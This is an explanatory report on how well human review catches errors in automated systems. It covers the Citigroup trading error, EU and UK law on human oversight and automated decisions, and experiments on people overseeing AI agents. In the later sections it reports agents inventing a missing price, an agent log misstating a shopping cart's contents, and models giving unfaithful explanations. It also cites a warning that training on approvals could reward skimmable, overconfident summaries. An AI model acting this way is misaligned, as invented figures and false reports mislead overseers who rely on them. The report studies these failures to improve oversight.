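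Selling began at 8:56:40. The trader had chosen an algorithm that sells each order in small pieces over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Selling gradually gave Citigroup time to notice the mistake. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a limit on how quickly orders could generate messages, regardless of their value. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

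It was a public holiday in Britain, and European markets had about a quarter less liquidity than normal, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Sweden's main share index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes, and European shares briefly lost about €300 billion. This was far more than the $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold, and one investment manager said other firms' algorithms and automatic sell orders had made the fall worse. Prices soon recovered most of their losses. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel any trades, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

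### Why the monitoring teams missed it

Citigroup had a team that watched its own traders' orders in the algorithmic system, but the team was on leave that day. At 8:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, monitoring passed to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. One post on the team had also been vacant for a year.

Within six seconds of the start of selling, the covering desk's monitoring tool received 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million, but the desk did not react. According to the PRA, the tool showed that the alerts all came from one trader, so a phone call could have stopped the selling almost immediately. Meanwhile, the desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out what had caused the fall.

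A separate risk team watched for signs of disorderly markets, using a system that received only some of the alerts. On 2 May the system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, which together covered most of the value. These figures are from the PRA; the FCA gives the same numbers but in places describes them as information alerts. The risk team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

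Some filtering is sensible, because a team that receives every alert may stop reading them. But in this case the number of alerts was the best evidence that something was wrong. A single message reporting that more than 200 of one trader's orders had been suspended would have been easier to notice than eight separate alerts or 234.

The trader found the mistake by accident after opening a different system at 9:07, one that measures the firm's market exposure, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. This figure reflected the trades themselves, so it revealed the mistake that the faulty value field had hidden.

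The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began and, by the PRA's approximate count, 15 minutes after the order was entered. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so the three and a half minutes between the first sign of trouble and the cancellation may have added about $350 million to the sales.

### Why the hard limits did better

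The controls that stopped most of the basket worked even if nobody was paying attention. The hard limits cancelled orders, and the suspended orders stayed suspended unless monitoring staff released them. The soft warnings, the confirmation screen and the 284 alerts let the orders continue unless someone noticed the problem and acted. The covering desk also failed to respond to the suspensions, but this did no further harm because those orders had already stopped trading.

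The hard limits still let through $196 billion, mainly because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, and the orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had also had a hard limit on a basket's total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire basket.

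That conclusion depends on how the limit handles missing data. London's soft limit on total value could not calculate the total that morning, and a hard limit using the same data would have worked only if it rejected any basket it could not value. Citigroup had another hard limit that did not need the index price because it compared numbers of shares. It blocked any order sent straight to an exchange that exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily trading volume. Both regulators found that this limit would have stopped every order in the basket if Citigroup had also applied it to orders sent through its algorithms.

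On 5 May Citigroup cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit would have stopped much more of the basket, but 291 orders of just under $250 million could still add up to almost $73 billion. On 13 May the firm added a $4 billion limit on the total and extended the 95% volume limit to orders like these.

A $4 billion limit is still 69 times the size of the $58 million basket the trader wanted. A basket 50 times too large would be worth $2.9 billion and could pass all the value limits. Citigroup can't set the hard limit just above $58 million, because its traders sometimes need to make much larger trades. Soft warnings can catch errors below the hard limit, but only if they are rare enough for traders to take them seriously.

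Some hospitals use a stricter check for dangerous prescriptions that a doctor can override only by taking a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. A trading firm could similarly require a second person to approve unusually large baskets. That person would need to know the trade's purpose, because the trader in this case would have sincerely said the figures were right.

Hard limits also need protection from the people and software they restrict. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders changed a value limit in another system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit. In January 2021, a software bug switched off several checks on orders. Nobody noticed until May, when an exchange detected that Citigroup was sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received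 no warning because the bug had switched off the check that should have produced one.

### The fines

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London subsidiary £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Each fine included a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of weak trading controls, which the regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about.

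According to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), the German regulator fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against mistaken orders. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reports that the Finnish exchange fined Citigroup a further €350,000 over the events of 2 May.

The FCA started its calculation from the revenue earned since May 2013 by the London desks that used the order-entry system. In that month, the New York desk introduced a limit on total value, which London still lacked nine years later.

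## What the law counts as human review

The Citigroup trader saw an absurd total on a confirmation screen and had the authority to cancel, but clicked "OK". European and British laws on human review mostly cover what a reviewer must be able to see, understand and change, and rarely require evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services such as welfare benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The text of the rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

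- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar, much like the off switch that EU trading rules require.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a supervisor on the loop could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Like the US directive on autonomous weapons, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review.

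Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful item on the list, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Developers who had heard of security problems with coding agents were more likely than others to approve some actions without looking closely.

### Who has to do what, and from when

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must identify any measures the deployer should take. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental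 rights.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, which may matter more. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

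None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

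Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. For example, if a vendor first sells a hiring system in November 2027 and an employer buys an unchanged copy in 2029, neither would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

### When a score counts as a decision

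The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies to many automated decisions. Article 22, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

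Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could seemingly avoid it easily by having a person sign at the end. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made a similar workaround harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. It could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

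The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know.

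After this judgment, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final step to someone else. However, the court did not say how often decisions must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because careful loan officers would agree with an accurate score most of the time. A bank could make a better case by showing that its officers consider other evidence, such as recent payslips, and sometimes lend to people with low scores because of it.

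### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, in which software evaluates someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

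The UK also made it easier for organisations to automate decisions. The EU prohibits automating significant decisions, with some exceptions, whereas UK organisations can automate most of them if they provide four safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

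The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a meaningfully involved person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
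- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision and before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. In the ICO's example of human involvement, software flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the clocking-in data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

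These criteria cover information, skill and authority, but don't explicitly mention time. The guidance may also change. The consultation closed on 29 May, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the ICO was still gathering material for a legally required code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

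Under the UK definition, an organisation can avoid the four safeguards by persuading a regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. If the regulator accepts a token review, the people affected lose those safeguards without getting a real check in return.

### A clerk with 200 benefit decisions a day

Suppose a benefits office uses software that reads each application, works out what the applicant is entitled to and drafts a letter. A clerk who approves 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, without breaks, spends an average of two minutes and 15 seconds on each.

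Under the AI Act, software that a public authority uses to assess entitlement to benefits is high-risk. Once the duties apply, the office could meet many of them on paper by training the clerk, explaining the drafts and providing a button to reject them. But a clerk who has two minutes may still be unable to interpret a draft based on a 30-page medical file. A regulator could argue that the office had failed to provide the necessary support, but the Act leaves room for dispute about how much time that support must include.

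Under the EU's GDPR, refusing a benefit has a legal effect. If a clerk signs almost every draft decision without looking at the application, the decisions are probably solely automated despite the signature. The SCHUFA judgment supports this only by analogy, because it concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If the decisions are solely automated, the office would probably need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards.

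The clearest answer is in the ICO's draft guidance, under which decisions about benefits are significant and the clerk should consider the relevant data in every case. If the clerk does this for 20 cases and signs the other 180 without doing so, those 180 decisions are solely automated. They may still be lawful, but the office would have to provide the four safeguards. For a disability benefit that depends on health data, the office would also need to meet one of the stricter conditions, such as having a law that authorises the decision and a substantial public interest.

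The average of two minutes doesn't settle the matter, because some drafts take longer to check than others. If 170 of the drafts are renewals in which only one figure has changed, the clerk might check each in a minute. That would leave 280 minutes for the other 30, or more than nine minutes each.

### Evidence that the review is real

A log of signatures would show only that the clerk pressed a button. Better records would show which documents the clerk opened and how long each type of case took. If a complicated disability claim takes no longer than a simple renewal, the clerk probably isn't reading the claim. The office should also be able to show that the clerk can miss the target of 200 without penalty, since someone who risks a bad appraisal for working slowly has little real authority to stop and investigate.

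ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, recommends tracking how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it. Routine agreement is a useful warning sign, but, as with coding agents, the rate at which reviewers reject outputs doesn't measure the share of errors they catch.

The office can estimate the catch rate by having other staff decide a random sample of the approved cases from scratch, without seeing the drafts. Suppose the clerk handles 4,000 drafts in a month, rightly corrects 16 and approves 3,984. Other staff then examine 400 of the approved cases and find six errors:

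- estimated errors among all approved drafts: 6 / 400 × 3,984 = about 60
- estimated catch rate: 16 / (16 + 60) = about 21%

With only six errors in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 42%. The result is still much more informative than the approval rate, and the office could narrow the range by checking more cases. If appeals take longer than six months, the AI Act's minimum retention period, the office should keep the relevant records for longer.

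Successful appeals are also evidence of missed errors, but they don't show how many there are. An applicant who receives £12 a week too little may not know it, and one who receives too much has little reason to appeal.

### The argument that these rules do harm

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies demand. The policies can then make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can reassure the public that a person checks every decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

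In the example, the benefits office could truthfully say that a clerk had approved every letter, even though the clerk missed about four in five errors. Without that reassurance, the office might not have introduced the software. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adopting the system.

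The evidence on reviewers supports part of this criticism. The testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents missed most of the dangerous commands, but participants in another experiment stopped more than half of the actions that went too far, and JPL's engineers improved Claude's Mars route. The claim that human review always fails is therefore too strong. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is easier to defend, because neither Article 14 nor the UK's definition explicitly requires an office to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

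Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise a different problem, using policing as their example. They distinguish narrow AI, which does one defined task, from general-purpose AI, such as a language model that can summarise a case file or assess a risk. With narrow AI, an officer may receive a score with a known error rate and decide whether it makes sense given other information, without having to repeat the calculation.

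When a language model writes a summary for a police officer, it does analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. In the first case the summary is redundant, and in the second the officer redoes the work that the software was meant to save. They therefore consider it incoherent to promise both the full time saving and the full protection of human judgement. They recommend that police pause operational use until researchers have developed ways to evaluate the models in specific policing tasks.

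The model's explanation may not help the reviewer much. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a language model can give a persuasive account of its reasoning that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer. A benefits clerk who reads only the explanation in the draft could therefore judge whether it sounds convincing without checking whether the applicant qualifies.

### When checking costs less than redoing the work

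Relins and Birks's argument is too strong when people can verify an output in parts. Finding the right rule among hundreds may take an hour, but confirming that it applies takes a minute. In the benefits office, the clerk could check the applicant's income against a payslip, and ordinary software could recalculate the payment.

Summaries are harder to check, because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model reduces a 60-page file to 15 statements and gives a page reference for each. At 20 seconds per statement, the clerk could check them all in five minutes, whereas reading the file at two minutes a page would take two hours. Checking the statements would catch an invented diagnosis but not the omission of a doctor's letter on page 47, because no reference would lead the clerk to that page. To find omissions, someone has to read the file or know what it ought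 to contain.

A reviewer with extra information can also find errors without redoing the analysis. A clerk who has just spoken to the applicant may know about a lost job that isn't in the file. Relins and Birks accept that people can add such knowledge to the output of narrow AI, and people can add it to a language model's output too. But such a review catches only the errors that the extra information happens to reveal.

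### Sampling and aiming the review

An office can also save time by checking only a random sample of decisions. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the software is wrong and to find recurring errors. If the software misreads one type of payslip, a sample may reveal the pattern, and the office can then correct every affected case. But sampling does not help an applicant whose unusual case was outside the sample, and under the ICO's draft guidance the unchecked decisions remain solely automated.

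Focusing review on risky cases works better for individuals. Suppose 30 of the day's 200 drafts would refuse or reduce a benefit. The clerk could spend 15 minutes on each, which would fill the day, and let the other 170 go out automatically with the legal safeguards. In the EU, the office would also need an exception to Article 22 for those 170. Some would still contain errors, such as an award that is too low, or one so high that the office later demands the money back.

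This approach depends on knowing in advance which cases are risky. Relins and Birks point out that a summary of a police incident may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. The officer who approved the summary may not have known anyone would use it that way. Benefit decisions are easier to sort because the draft shows whether someone will lose money. However, if the software wrongly classified a reduction as a routine renewal, the clerk would not review it.

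### Whether a named reviewer helps people appeal

A reviewer who misses many errors might still be useful if applicants can ask them for an explanation, provided the reviewer knows why the office made the decision and can reopen it. A clerk who spent two minutes on the case may remember nothing about it and have only the software's explanation to offer.

An appeal doesn't require a person to have approved the original decision. UK law gives people the right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. An official who spends an hour on one disputed case may give the applicant a fairer hearing than a clerk who approved 200 cases that day, but the official needs the original evidence and the power to change the result.

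Appeals work best for errors that the applicant can recognise and the office can reverse. They are much less useful if the applicant can't tell that the payment is wrong, or has already lost a home by the time the office corrects it. In those cases, someone has to find the error before the letter goes out.

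## Testing reviewers and improving the conditions of review

Since 2025, several research groups have tested how many faults people notice in AI agents' plans and finished work. People often trusted plausible but wrong plans, and letting them check or edit the agent's work improved the results only in some tasks.

### Editing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, then turned each step into an action, such as a bank transfer. Three of the six plans were flawed. One group left everything to the agent, a second could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and a fourth could do both.

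| Task | Agent's plan | People who judged the plan correctly (range across groups) | Correct results with no involvement | Correct results with involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
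| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

A judgment counted as correct if the person trusted a faultless plan or distrusted a flawed one. People who could edit a plan judged their edited version.

The currency task shows misplaced trust most clearly. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. Trusting the credit card plan was not unreasonable, because it usually produced the right result even though the researchers rated it as imperfect.

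Editing raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans because some people changed steps that were already right. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct with no involvement and 56% with involvement in both stages, but the difference was not significant. People who got involved also reported more mental effort and frustration.

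The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than 2026 models, so the results provide little evidence of how often today's agents write bad plans. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result.

### Why a reasonable process misleads people

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system in which an agent drafts a plan for a task, the user edits it, and the agent starts work once the user accepts. The designers expected this to reduce later corrections and to let users add what they know about the task.

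*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice this system's errors, in three studies of 12 people each. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

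In the second study, people judged finished tasks using summaries the researchers had made by hand. They spotted 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can easily give this impression, because "find the youth price" is a sensible step even if the agent then makes up the price.

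For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a clearer display leads to better review.

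Asking reviewers a question may work better than showing them more information. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. After giving a first opinion, one group had to choose a step and name an assumption behind it. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

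Naming an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Combining it with the what-if question did not help further. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though it worked less well, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to which checks an organisation should use.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how people check finished code. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but had a hidden defect. The instructions had explained that these tests covered only basic functions. People fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

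In 65 of these 71 failures, people did more than run the required tests, but in 23 cases the extra checks were general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases people examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. People recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases.

In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A record that someone ran three tests is therefore weak evidence of a good review unless it also shows which errors the tests could have caught.

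### Why approving a plan does not cover what happens later

Many developers pay closest attention to an agent's plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put considerable effort into planning and rarely watched the agent work. When they reviewed the result, many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One, who looked only at the plan and the outcome, said, "I don't care what it does in between". *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) also reports that engineers paid the most attention during planning and less once the agent began producing large amounts of code and text.

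A plan is short and easy to change, so concentrating on it makes sense up to a point, but it is only a prediction of what the agent will do. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) called agents "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project.

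The trip to Japan in He and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can fail even when its plan is correct. Working alone, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time. Even a perfect review of the plan would not have prevented these failures. When people could correct individual actions, the success rate rose to 22% or 23%.

Approval can cover only what the reviewer could reasonably foresee. Someone who approves the step "find the youth price" has not agreed to let the agent invent a price if the aquarium's website doesn't list one. Yet an agent that could never depart from its plan would stop at every broken link. It is better to allow small departures and require new approval for important ones, such as spending more than planned, using an account the plan didn't mention or making an assumption that changes the answer.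 In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these rules by comparing each action with the approved budget or list of files. It can't easily detect an invented price, which looks like any other number, so it would have to rely on the agent to report that the price was assumed.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

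In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities they need for it. Their argument has four steps:

1. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs knowledge of the work, attention and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves.
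3. Agents take over that work and leave people to approve it.
4. As their abilities fade, people rely more on superficial signs of quality, such as fluent writing.

The paper adds that training could make the problem worse. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, the next version of the agent may produce more of these summaries. This could happen without anyone intending it, though the paper presents it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

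There is some evidence for the first step, though it comes from small groups. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven people who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. The study found no clear sign that experience with AI agents had made people better or worse at review.

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced it to 22.4%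 in the three months after.

Lost skill is a plausible explanation, but the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods the study compared. In the later period, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Since the software was meant to help them find more growths, this suggests that lost skill may not explain the whole decline.

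The result applies only partly to people who review agents' plans. The doctors still performed every examination themselves, whereas someone who approves plans may do almost none of the underlying work and could lose more skill. But rapid visual search may fade faster than the ability to question a budget or read code. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how often they caught the AI's mistakes. It is reasonable evidence that experienced professionals can lose skill within months, but it can't be used to estimate how much a plan reviewer would lose.

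Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that search engines return documents for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why adaptation might be hard but doesn't show that it will fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They may simply have learned that the study contained traps, but the improvement also suggests that people can get better at review if they find out what they missed, which many reviewers never do.

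### What a 99% approval rate can hide

An organisation might start assessing its reviewers by measuring how often they approve plans. Suppose three reviewers each see 10,000 plans and approve 99%.

| | Faulty plans received | Faulty plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Catch rate | Faulty plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| Reviewer B | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 99 |
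| Reviewer C | 500 | 90 | 10 | 18% | 410 |

Reviewer A is excellent, reviewer B does no better than someone who rejects plans at random, and reviewer C lets through the most faults. The approval rate can't distinguish them because it depends on three unknown quantities:

share rejected = share faulty × catch rate + share good × rate of wrongly rejecting good plans

An organisation can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors in the plans they review. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The organisation must make sure that a plan with a planted error can't run even if the reviewer approves it. It also has to choose the errors carefully. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so planting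 only obvious errors can give almost any reviewer a high catch rate. Errors copied from past incidents are a better test.

Planted errors should also be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them, which makes measurement slow. If a reviewer catches 32 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90%. At one planted error per 100 plans, someone who reviews 20 plans a day would need 200 working days to see 40, so most organisations would have to pool results from several reviewers.

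Review time is easier to collect and, as with the benefits clerk, should rise with the complexity of the case. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But fixing a defect takes time too, so the difference doesn't prove that people find more defects when they check more slowly. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be even less useful. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

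Overrides are informative if the organisation compares them with later outcomes. Suppose reviewers used to change or reject 5% of plans and now do so for 1%. People should later discover fewer faults per 1,000 approved plans if the software has improved, and more if the reviewers have stopped paying attention. It is harder to tell whether a particular override was right, because a rejected plan never runs. Sales eventually show whether a planner or the software made the better forecast, but in most other work the organisation would have to simulate the rejected plan or ask a second expert who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision.

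All these measures involve watching employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data in performance appraisals and that people may start working to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors could reject every plan that looks slightly unusual. The organisation should therefore also count how many good plans each reviewer rejects.

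A company that never tests its reviewers has little basis for relying on them. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one of the system's safeguards, which a company has to validate like any other. Under the framework, the company would assess the risk before counting any protection from review.

### Giving reviewers better questions and better evidence

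Sending reviewers fewer requests gives them more time for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the agent to ask more questions about unclear instructions, preferably all at once. Such questions could help people notice the agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, only two of the 12 people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them noticed because the agent asked.

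However, an agent can ask about an assumption only if it recognises that it is making one. There is also little direct evidence that people catch more faults when they receive fewer requests. The case for this remedy rests mainly on workload and on what users say they want.

A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the machine's, which helps prevent anchoring. Ghosh and colleagues cite some experimental support for this from 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. In one of their designs, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion.

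Writing a complete plan in advance would often take too long, so a reviewer could instead list the budget, the deadline and anything the agent must not touch, then check the agent's plan against that list. This takes a minute or two but catches only problems the reviewer thought of beforehand.

Independent data helps when the agent's account is wrong. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The user believed the log, but the cart contained only two items, which the user could have seen in seconds by looking at it. One participant complained that an agent's citations keep people on the agent's path because they lead only to the sources it chose. Another common shortcut is to give two agents the same task and trust the result if they agree, as one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did. This can catch random mistakes,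 but two agents that read the same outdated web page will probably agree on the same wrong answer.

This remedy has the most support from real cases, including the Mars route and the strike on the school in Minab. It is also one of the few that could still work if reviewers' skills decline, because comparing a log with a shopping cart doesn't require expertise.

### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

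Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but they don't report how much any of these improves catch rates. At best, rotation restores the performance of a fresh reviewer. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so rotation would not have made them good reviewers. Rotation can also bring in a reviewer who doesn't know why the plan exists or what went wrong last week.

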